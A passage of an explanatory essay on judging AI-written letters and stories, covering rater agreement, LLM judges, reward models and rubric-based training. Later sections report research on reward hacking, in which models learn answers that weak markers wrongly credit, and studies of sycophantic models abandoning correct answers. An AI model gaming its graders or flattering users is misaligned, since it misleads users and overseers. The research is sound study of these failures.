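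A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on roughly 55% of pairs, when chance alone would have given about 51%. Their average preference for the AI text was still statistically clear because there were so many readers. A large panel can measure average taste precisely and still be nearly useless for predicting what the next reader will like. A developer who serves millions of people may care most about the average, but it is of little help to the tenant, who is writing to one landlord.

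The reversal also shows that the trained writers had no fixed preference for human work, since they never knew which passage was human. They seem to have disliked particular features of the prompted models' writing. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the trained writers were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores. Most of that link remains unexplained, with the density of clichés accounting for about 16% of it.

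The later paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases with the prompted models, and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. Its 131 general readers preferred the AI text throughout. The paper describes the same writing task with 28 writers and 50 authors, so it appears to reanalyze the same experiment and adds little independent confirmation. The 82.7% figure is based on the majority vote in each case, which helps explain why it is higher than the share of individual votes for the human text.

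The paper also analyses the reasons the judges gave. General readers mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

Most of the experts' criteria matter little in a letter complaining to a landlord about a boiler. The landlord may be happy with a conventional phrase that a novelist would cut, and in a condolence letter a familiar phrase might even be a comfort. For a complaint, the general readers' concern with clarity looks closer to what matters. A creative-writing degree therefore doesn't guarantee that someone judges letters better, and a developer would need to test whether it helps.

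### Experts who can see the whole file

Patwardhan and colleagues used a different kind of expert. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks. Each task had a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and files and then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one from a human professional and the rest from models.

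Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each task, three experts judged each of three outputs from every model, which makes nine comparisons per model. The experts considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy, and gave detailed reasons for their rankings.

Even with that much care, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If chance would produce 50% agreement, this gives a kappa of 0.42, almost the same as the trained writers' kappa for the quality of prompted passages. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time.

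Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Losing a comparison is therefore poor evidence that the work is unusable. A developer who wants to know whether a letter is fit to send also has to ask raters whether it is.

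The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are out of date. The tasks also left out communication between individuals, which excludes most letters like the tenant's. But the practice of giving graders the reference files can still be used for such letters. A reader who had the tenant's one email, her lease and a note of her aims could catch the invented letters in Draft A and notice that Draft B doesn't reflect her wish to stay on good terms. This takes more reading time, and she may not want strangers to see her correspondence.

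### Noise or taste

Two readers may disagree about a letter because one of them was careless or because they want different things from a letter. Averaging the votes makes sense in the first case, but in the second it can hide that a letter delights some people and irritates others.

Marco and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI-written stories reflects real differences in taste. They combined five earlier datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The readers were business students, paid online workers, literature students, critics and professional writers. A program measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varied.

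The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each reader. Each model used the differences in those features between two stories to predict which one the reader would rate higher. They recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped readers with similar patterns. The grouping used no information about anyone's expertise, but most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other. Readability and sentence complexity mattered more in the lay group, while variety of themes, rhythm and changes of mood mattered more in the expert group.

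This could explain why earlier studies contradict one another. Readers preferred the AI story in 58% of comparisons in the dataset with business students, but in only 13% and 2% of comparisons in the two datasets with literary experts.

The weakness of this argument is that each dataset had its own stories and largely its own kind of reader. The business students compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers, while experts in one dataset compared GPT-4's stories with an established novelist's. The two groups may have reached different verdicts partly because they read different stories. The same problem affects the reader profiles, since a feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and can't establish causes.

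The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this difficulty, because both groups judged the same pairs. Their opposite verdicts on quality are good evidence that some disagreement comes from taste, and the different reasons they gave also support this. But the general readers' kappa of 0.08 is evidence against a simple split into two tastes, because readers who shared a lay taste should have agreed with one another more often. Either tastes vary widely among general readers too, or many of their choices were close to arbitrary.

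An organiser could tell these explanations apart by showing readers some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers with stable but different tastes would repeat their earlier choices and disagree with one another, while readers who were more or less guessing would contradict themselves as often as they contradicted others.

Some disagreements come from differences in knowledge rather than taste. If one friend in ten knows about the tenant's single email and objects to the invented letters, that friend is right and the other nine are wrong, but a majority vote would discard the objection. Asking readers for their reasons is an easy way to guard against this, because a good reason can matter more than the vote count.

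### The sender as a judge

The tenant knows what happened and what she wants, so she can judge whether the letter gets those right better than any panel can. She is less able to judge how it will read to someone who doesn't know the story. She also can't judge the drafts blind, and if she has spent half an hour improving a letter with a friendly chatbot, her opinion of it may depend partly on how much she enjoyed the conversation.

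Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined how *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, affects what users think of the model. They used standing instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one. A baseline version had no special instructions.

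In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. The baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic.

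Accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version was also instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have objected to its manner rather than its disagreement.

Naveed and Fain also ran a writing study with 198 people. Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, asked one of the four versions for feedback at least twice, and made the changes themselves. The model could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them.

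A different model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the advice. It used criteria adapted from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Scores rose by an average of 0.30 points. The rise was 0.34 with the objective version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one, but after allowing for differences in the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality. People added an average of about 15 words with the objective version and about 7 with the mildly sycophantic one.

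So the more agreeable advisers did no detectable harm to these emails, but this is weak reassurance because the tasks were short and most participants rated their own English as advanced. No property manager read the emails. The study also didn't ask the writers to rate their finished emails, so it provides no direct evidence of how well senders judge their own letters.

The scores also didn't measure truthfulness. The instructions for the noise complaint asked writers to describe what they had already done about the problem, but the scenario didn't mention any such efforts, so anyone who followed the instructions had to make something up. A grader that rewards a full account of earlier efforts will also reward an invented one, like the one in the tenant's original Draft A.

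Naveed and Fain also compared the model's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a comment from the user. When the user claimed to really like the work, the baseline's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, compared with 65.2% for the objective version. Claiming to have written the work had a similar but smaller effect. If the tenant asks the model for a second opinion, she would learn more by pasting both drafts into a new conversation without saying which one she prefers.

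## Using language models as judges

If the tenant pastes both drafts into a new conversation and asks which is better, she is using an LLM judge. Developers automate the same comparison for thousands of pairs, because a model can compare two letters in seconds and at little cost. How reliable the verdict is depends on the kind of judge, how someone runs it, and whether they want to rank several models or choose between two particular letters.

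### Running a judge on the two drafts

The prompt should give the judge what a well-informed friend would need: the tenant's instructions, her one email and both drafts. Without the email, no judge could tell that the original Draft A invented two letters.

The prompt also needs criteria, such as "the landlord should see at once what she wants and by when". *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much criteria matter. The study used 10,794 creative and everyday comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. The criteria favouring winning answers were much like those favouring losing ones, since some people wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

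Without criteria, seven reward models picked the user's choice only 60% to 69% of the time. When given criteria, GPT-4.1 picked the answer the criteria favoured about 92% of the time. That figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o could see both answers when it wrote the criteria, whereas the tenant would write hers from her own aims.

A tester can ask a model to score each draft separately or to compare them. Scoring drafts separately stops one from affecting the other's mark, but models often give everything a high mark. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rate short explanations written by four models. The average mark for relevance was 4.99 or 5.00 out of 5 for every model, so these marks give a tester almost no basis for choosing between them. A comparison makes the judge choose, but the order of the drafts may affect its choice.

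To find out, the tester runs the comparison several times with Draft A first and several times with Draft B first. Suppose two judges give these results:

| Judge | A chosen when A comes first | A chosen when B comes first | A chosen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| Judge 2 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 |

Judge 1 mostly picks whichever draft comes first, so its choices don't show which letter is better. Judge 2's choices depend on the letters themselves, though they may still be wrong. A tester who always put Draft A first would miss this difference, because both judges would seem to strongly prefer Draft A.

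Finally, the tester combines the verdicts, perhaps from several models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. It also cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Testers can therefore use repeated runs to find inconsistent judges, but not to confirm that a consistent judge is accurate.

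### Prompted judges and reward models

The judges in the table are *prompted judges*, general-purpose models that follow instructions to compare texts. They need no special training, whereas a reward model must be trained on thousands of pairs of texts labeled with the one people preferred.

The simplest kind, a *score-only* reward model, reads a text and outputs a number with no explanation. During training, it scores the preferred text $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the loss

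$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a neural network estimating each text's strength. If the network scores Draft A 0.85 higher than Draft B, it predicts that 70% of readers would choose A. The loss is 0.36 if the reader in the training data chose A and 1.20 if the reader chose B. Wrong predictions lead to larger corrections when the network is more confident in them.

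A *reasoning* reward model writes an analysis before it picks the better text. Some prompted judges also reason first, but they haven't had the extra training on preferences.

### When neither text has an obvious mistake

Reward models reach about 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, factual errors and instruction-following. *Beyond Correctness* (Shuangshuang Ying, Yunwen Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, and both texts in each pair should be free of obvious errors.

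Twenty models each wrote five responses to every request. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

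| Kind of judge | Number of models | Average accuracy | Range across both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Prompted judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to spot objective errors. The fall from 95% to 52.7%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, fits that explanation.

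Their case for reasoning is weaker. The 81.8% they report for reasoning models, against 52.7% for score-only models, comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%. Among the prompted judges, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, got 68.7%.

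The benchmark's "functional" group is closest to the tenant's task. It includes cover letters, thank-you letters and apologies, along with meeting minutes and product manuals. The prompted judges averaged about 62% on this group in English but only 46% in Chinese. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70%, Claude 4 Opus 66% and o3 55%. So some of these judges could choose between competent documents modestly well, but a developer would have to find out which.

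The exact figures may be unreliable. The texts were only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792, but a judge that favoured longer texts would still have had an advantage. Two of the score-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight groups, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues don't describe swapping the order of the texts, so position bias may have pulled some prompted judges' results towards 50%. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

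### Stories and Reddit votes

Prompted judges did better on human-written stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. It has 2,480 pairs of stories for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

In each pair, the story with more votes counted as the better one. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the gap between them had to be at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it hadn't won merely by being visible for longer. Pairs were then removed until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

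Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and small open models scored roughly 56% to 66%. Among trained reward models, the best reached 78% with eight billion parameters or fewer. Training a reward model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, so the effect of reasoning varies by setup.

One objection is that Reddit votes don't measure quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing, social dynamics and an author's reputation can affect votes. A judge trained on them could learn that Reddit readers love twist endings, which wouldn't help it assess a tenant's letter.

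They tested this objection by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts. A trained reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 paid readers compared them. The readers preferred the reward model's top pick 56.4% of the time. This is some evidence that the reward model had learned more than Reddit's habits, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. The earlier version of the paper, by Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on these stories.

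The trained model also did poorly on five other sets of writing, mostly AI-written text and edited drafts. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and was within three points of 50% on three of the five. A developer who wants to judge letters would therefore need preferences about letters, ideally from the kind of people who receive them.

### Ranking models is easier than judging one letter

Some much higher figures come from averaging over many texts. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Chinese writing in a range of genres, including letters. Nine models each responded to 221 requests, and 36 experts scored the responses, two per text. For the automated scores, GPT-4o judged aspects such as language, logic and format separately and set weights for the more detailed criteria. A program then combined the marks.

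Feng and colleagues then averaged each model's scores over all its texts. The correlation between the nine automated averages and the nine human ones was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The automated and human averages ranked 33 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order.

A high correlation is less impressive than it sounds. A simple program that counted the words each text shared with a reference version reached 0.75, although nobody would trust it to choose between two letters. Repeated runs added little. For one GPT-4o judge with a detailed rubric, ten runs instead of one raised the cost from $1.31 to $13.17 and left the correlation at 0.89.

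Averaging can hide almost any amount of error on single texts. Suppose the judge's score for a letter is $m + e$ and a reader's score is $m + h$. Here $m$ is the general standard of the model that wrote the letter, while $e$ and $h$ are each one's reaction to that particular letter. If those reactions are unrelated, the correlations are

$$r_{\text{letter}} = \frac{V}{V+W}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = \frac{V}{V+W/n},$$

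where $V$ is the variance of $m$ across models, $W$ is the variance of the reactions (the same for both), and $n$ is the number of letters from each model. If $W$ is nine times $V$, the correlation for single letters is only 0.10. With 221 letters per model, the correlation for the averages is 0.96.

In this example the judge would be excellent for choosing a model, but it wouldn't help the tenant choose between her two drafts. Both come from the same model, so $m$ is the same for each, and the judge's preference depends entirely on reactions that the reader doesn't share.

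Real judges usually do better than that on single texts, but not by much. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted judges with human ratings on five tasks, such as writing product descriptions and planning trips. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B scored between 0.03 and 0.33. Ignoring ties, they ordered between 51% and 67% of pairs as people did.

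A small number of human ratings can sometimes improve a judge. Ryan and colleagues had a program generate possible criteria and weight them using about 80 ratings. Agreement with human ratings (tau) rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for product descriptions with Qwen3-32B, but fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for travel plans with GPT-4o-mini.

Correlation also ignores constant differences in severity. A judge that marks every letter two points lower than a human reader correlates perfectly with that reader but never gives the same mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore screened 54 models by correlation first and then by kappa. Kappa was 0.79 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4, close to the 0.80 between human annotators. But annotators who agree that closely are marking something much less contested than the literary passages that divided general readers.

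Feng and colleagues also compared model judges on single texts. Each model's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of the other models. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human scores, while GPT-4o and GLM-4 correlated very poorly with them. The human experts' scores correlated at 0.67 with one another. This suggests that the models share preferences that people don't, so a unanimous panel of models is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

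### One landlord, or most readers

An LLM judge can agree with the majority of readers more often than two readers agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judge and 288 people compared arguments on one topic. The judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while any two people agreed 56% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader for professional work also came close to human experts.

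If two people agree on 56% of pairs, a typical person agrees with the majority of a large panel on at most about 67%. The judge's 72% is only a little higher, so it doesn't mean that the judge understood readers better than they understood one another.

It is also much less useful for predicting a single reader. If every pair splits readers 67 to 33 and the judge finds the majority's choice 72% of the time, it matches a randomly chosen reader in

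$$0.72 \times 0.67 + 0.28 \times 0.33 \approx 57\%$$

of cases. The tenant's landlord is one such reader, so even a judge with good results on average would tell her little about him or her.

In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 LLM judges and seven people compared two responses. All seven people rated the first as warmer and the second as more direct, and no LLM judge rated them the opposite way. The models also rated the first as wordier and more polite. Yet 15 of the 21 models preferred it overall, while the people preferred the direct one by four to three. A single pair with seven human readers can't establish a general difference in taste, especially since the source dataset had cut the warm response short. But the example shows how LLM judges can describe two texts as people do and still weigh the same qualities differently.

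There is less evidence about current models and real correspondence. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) covers workplace emails by people, by models, and by people whose drafts a model then edited. Several models compared emails for the same scenario and chose the one that better achieved its goal. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the predicted chance that email A beats email B is

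$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. An email with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons.

These ratings measure what the judge models prefer and do not show how a human landlord would respond. The models' preferences could matter directly if the landlord uses a model to sort or summarise incoming mail, and the researchers chose several judges because they expect models to read a lot of workplace email. The scores that GPT-5.6-Sol gave to complaint emails in Naveed and Fain's study also do not show how a human recipient would respond.

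### Length, position, style and severity

Judges can learn to prefer longer texts from their training data. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their story pairs for length, the longer story had won 65% of the time. A small reward model they trained on the unbalanced pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The GPT-4o judging method in *HoWToBench* did not always favor longer texts. They scored slightly lower when models wrote from an outline (correlation of −0.18) or a brief topic (−0.12), but higher when models filled gaps in an existing text (0.38).

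The tenant's warm draft, Draft A, is also her longer one, so the judge might prefer it for its length. She could test this by shortening Draft A without making it colder and checking whether the judge still chooses it.

Position bias is easier to measure, because the tester knows that a swap changes nothing about the letters. If a judge reverses its choice in a share $f$ of pairs after the swap, and is right in a share $a$ of the others, its average accuracy over both orders is

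$$(1-f)\,a + \frac{f}{2}.$$

Fein and colleagues averaged over both orders to get their 73% accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its verdict had changed with the order on 20% of pairs, it would have been right on about 79% of the rest. A developer can therefore get more reliable verdicts by treating reversals as ties, but those pairs will have no verdict.

Judges may also favour their own style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises earlier research in which models recognised and preferred their own writing. Later work linked this to how familiar the text seemed to the model, so a judge might also favour another model with a similar style. Overton found no clear sign of the bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own explanations an average of 4.55 out of 5 across nine criteria, and the other three models' averages were between 4.52 and 4.55. But nobody had independently rated the explanations,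 so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

Overton then told the judge to be "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The other models' averages fell by 0.15 to 0.17 points, but GPT-OSS's own average fell by 0.25, which moved it from second place to last. Most of its extra drop came from coherence, where its score fell from 4.86 to 3.63 although the explanations hadn't changed. The harsher instructions spread the scores out more, but without human ratings there is no way to know which ranking was better. A developer comparing letters should at least keep the wording of the judge's instructions fixed.

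Some judges also overlook serious damage to a text. Feng and colleagues took 50 texts and removed up to three sentences or paragraphs from each. A GPT-4o judge that chose its own criteria lowered its average score only from 6.82 to 6.76. When they turned the texts into poems, though the requests weren't for poems, the average rose to 7.64. The method that scores each aspect separately gave lower scores in both cases. A judge that chooses its own criteria might barely lower its score if Draft A left out the repair deadline.

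### Asking for faults instead of a verdict

The tenant could instead ask the model to list faults, then decide for herself which matter. She could ask it to quote the words at issue and explain how the landlord might object to them. With her email in the prompt, it might point out that the original Draft A claims two letters, or that Draft B gives no sign of goodwill. It might also criticize both drafts for not mentioning the landlord's legal duty, and she could ignore that if she thinks mentioning it would sour the relationship.

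The tenant can check each of these points, which she can't do with a bare statement that A is better. In the *JudgeProfile* example, the models and people agreed about which response was warmer and which was more direct. This suggests that a model could describe the options while the tenant decides how much warmth she wants.

The main danger is that the list will be incomplete or wrong. A clinician who relied on the Stanford program for patient messages, even the version with past replies, would have missed about two-fifths of the errors the physician marked. More than half of the program's flags would have been for points the physician hadn't raised.

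A convincing explanation is also poor evidence that the judge is right. Fein and colleagues examined the reasons judges gave for choosing between stories. Judges were right more often when they discussed the plot, but most other features of their explanations had little relation to accuracy. A model can also find more fault with the same text because it was asked to, as with Overton's harsh prompt, so the number of faults it lists is a poor measure of the text's quality.

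In Naveed and Fain's writing study, scores rose after feedback, but this is only weak evidence that critiques help. Everyone received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from writing a second draft. One model wrote the feedback and another scored the drafts, so the higher scores may reflect changes that a human reader wouldn't consider improvements.

A better experiment would give people letters with planted errors, along with the records they need to check them. Half the participants would see a model's list of faults, including some it had flagged wrongly, and half would work alone. The researchers could count how many real errors each group corrected and how many good sentences it made worse. They should also include letters for which the model finds no faults, because an empty list could make people less vigilant, as a run of good drafts may have done with the physicians.

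## Rubrics, and what happens when models are trained on them

A model asked to list the faults in a letter has to decide what counts as a fault, and its criteria may change from one attempt to the next. A rubric sets the criteria in advance and assigns points to each, replacing the question of whether a letter is good with several smaller ones, such as whether it sets a deadline. The points add up to a score that a developer can use to train a model, but the model may learn to score higher without writing better letters.

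### Scoring the two drafts

Let $w_k$ be the points for criterion $k$, and let $s_k$ be 1 if the letter meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the points earned divided by the points available:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the tenant uses five criteria to mark Draft B and the original Draft A, which still has the invented letters. She then adds a sixth for truthfulness.

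| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault and gives its date | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets a deadline for the repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States the sum requested | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Is courteous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes account of the landlord's position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for five criteria | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Contains no false statement | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total for six criteria | 14 | 10 | 12 |

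Draft A gets the point for the landlord's position because it offers access for the plumber on any weekday. It scores 100% on the first five criteria, against 80% for the other draft, but 71% against 86% when the score includes truthfulness.

That result depends on truthfulness being worth four points. If it is worth $w$ points, Draft A scores $10/(10+w)$ and Draft B scores $(8+w)/(10+w)$, so B wins only if $w$ is more than 2. The tenant thinks she shouldn't send a false statement however courteous the rest of the letter is, and no value of $w$ quite captures that. She would do better to make truthfulness a pass-or-fail check and count points only for letters that pass. A marker who hadn't seen her email would probably give Draft A all 14 points.

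A developer can also write the criterion as a penalty for containing a false statement. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the four points to any letter that avoids the fault, so the scores stay at 10/14 and 12/14. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, instead subtracts penalties from the points earned and leaves them out of the points available, so Draft A would score 6/10 and Draft B 8/10. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rubric counts faults.

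### Who writes the criteria

The tenant's rubric would be useless for a condolence letter. WritingBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of writing, deals with this by having a language model write separate criteria for each request. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

Separate criteria seem to help in training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on health questions. Its HealthBench score improved by 8.3% with 13 general criteria and by 13.5% with criteria written for each question. But HealthBench also scores answers on criteria written for each question, which may have favoured the second method.

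Experts can't write rubrics for tens of thousands of training requests, so developers often have models do it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from RubricHub, a large automated collection whose medical rubrics average about 30 criteria. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion rewards a brief, direct answer. Others reward a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and using each of two medical names for the injury twice. A parent who only wanted to know the age range would probably find the top-scoring answer tiresome.

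### Training on rubric scores

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. With a rubric, each round works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a request but doesn't show it the rubric.
2. The model writes several responses, usually 8 or 16 in the experiments below.
3. Another model, the marker, reads each response and decides which criteria it meets.
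4. A program converts those decisions into a score for each response.
5. The program adjusts the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

In a common method called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four letters score 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, their values of $\hat A$ are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The program reinforces everything about the last letter, including features that had nothing to do with its score.

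The program compares letters within a group, so a criterion has no effect if every letter meets it or every letter fails it. For example, if every draft for a request mentions earlier letters that never existed, a truthfulness criterion can't reduce such inventions on that request, whatever its weight.

Someone who wants a single letter can skip the training and put the rubric in the prompt. In one experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model's answers to medical questions earned 25% of the available points before training and at most 38% during it. The untrained model earned 75% when the rubric was in its prompt. The tenant, for example, can tell the model to include the date, the deadline and the sum.

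### When the marker makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a rising score meant better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In separate runs, they used a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked the answers on the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

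When marking answers from the untrained model, the weak marker agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger marker agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the marker had just begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak marker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger marker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. It rose similarly when larger models were trained with the weak marker. So a developer can't judge a marker only by its accuracy before training, because the model gradually learns to write answers that the marker gets wrong.

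The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here adapt them to the tenant's letter.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving full credit for part of a criterion | 36% | The letter describes the fault but leaves out its date. |
| Treating something implied as if the text stated it | 35% | The letter calls the rent high for a cold flat, and the marker credits a request for 150 off. |
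| Accepting something related or vaguer | 29% | "Please treat this as urgent" counts as a deadline. |

The weak marker made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of kinds was nearly the same. Splitting "describes the fault and gives its date" into two criteria should prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

HealthBench provided a separate check on the medical runs. With the weak marker, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger marker, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

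Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}},$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, a word or piece of a word. A value close to zero means that the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell closely with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak marker it stalled or reversed midway through training, while the marker's own scores kept climbing. A developer could stop training at that point.

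### When the rubric leaves something out

A marker can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's medical answers before and after training under the stronger marker. The panel judged 500 pairs, once by the rubric and once by overall quality.

Both methods produced a clear winner for 432 pairs. The trained model won 373 of these (86%) under the rubric, but the untrained model won 355 (82%) on overall quality. In 304 pairs, the trained model won under the rubric but lost on overall quality. The paper's text gives slightly different rates, 85.8% and 78.4%, but the same reversal.

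Training raised the answers' average completeness score from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The $\Delta$ measure would not have revealed these declines, because it kept improving until the end of the run.

A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% were for avoiding faults, and only 3.6% were for correct content. If truthfulness carried 3.6% of the points in the tenant's rubric, the original Draft A would beat Draft B by 96% to 81%. It is much easier to list what a letter should contain than every way it could go wrong.

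HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their points for avoiding faults, and the reversal was weaker there. The trained model won 68% of the clear cases when judged by the rubric, and the untrained model won 57% when judged on overall quality. This fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the balance of points and retraining.

No person compared the answers before and after training. The panel also had its own criteria. It rated completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall mark, and was told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Part of the reversal may therefore come from differences between the two sets of criteria, though most patients would surely prefer the panel's.

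A letter rubric that gives points for describing earlier attempts to solve the problem could teach a model to invent them.

### Planting a bias on purpose

Real markers have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score

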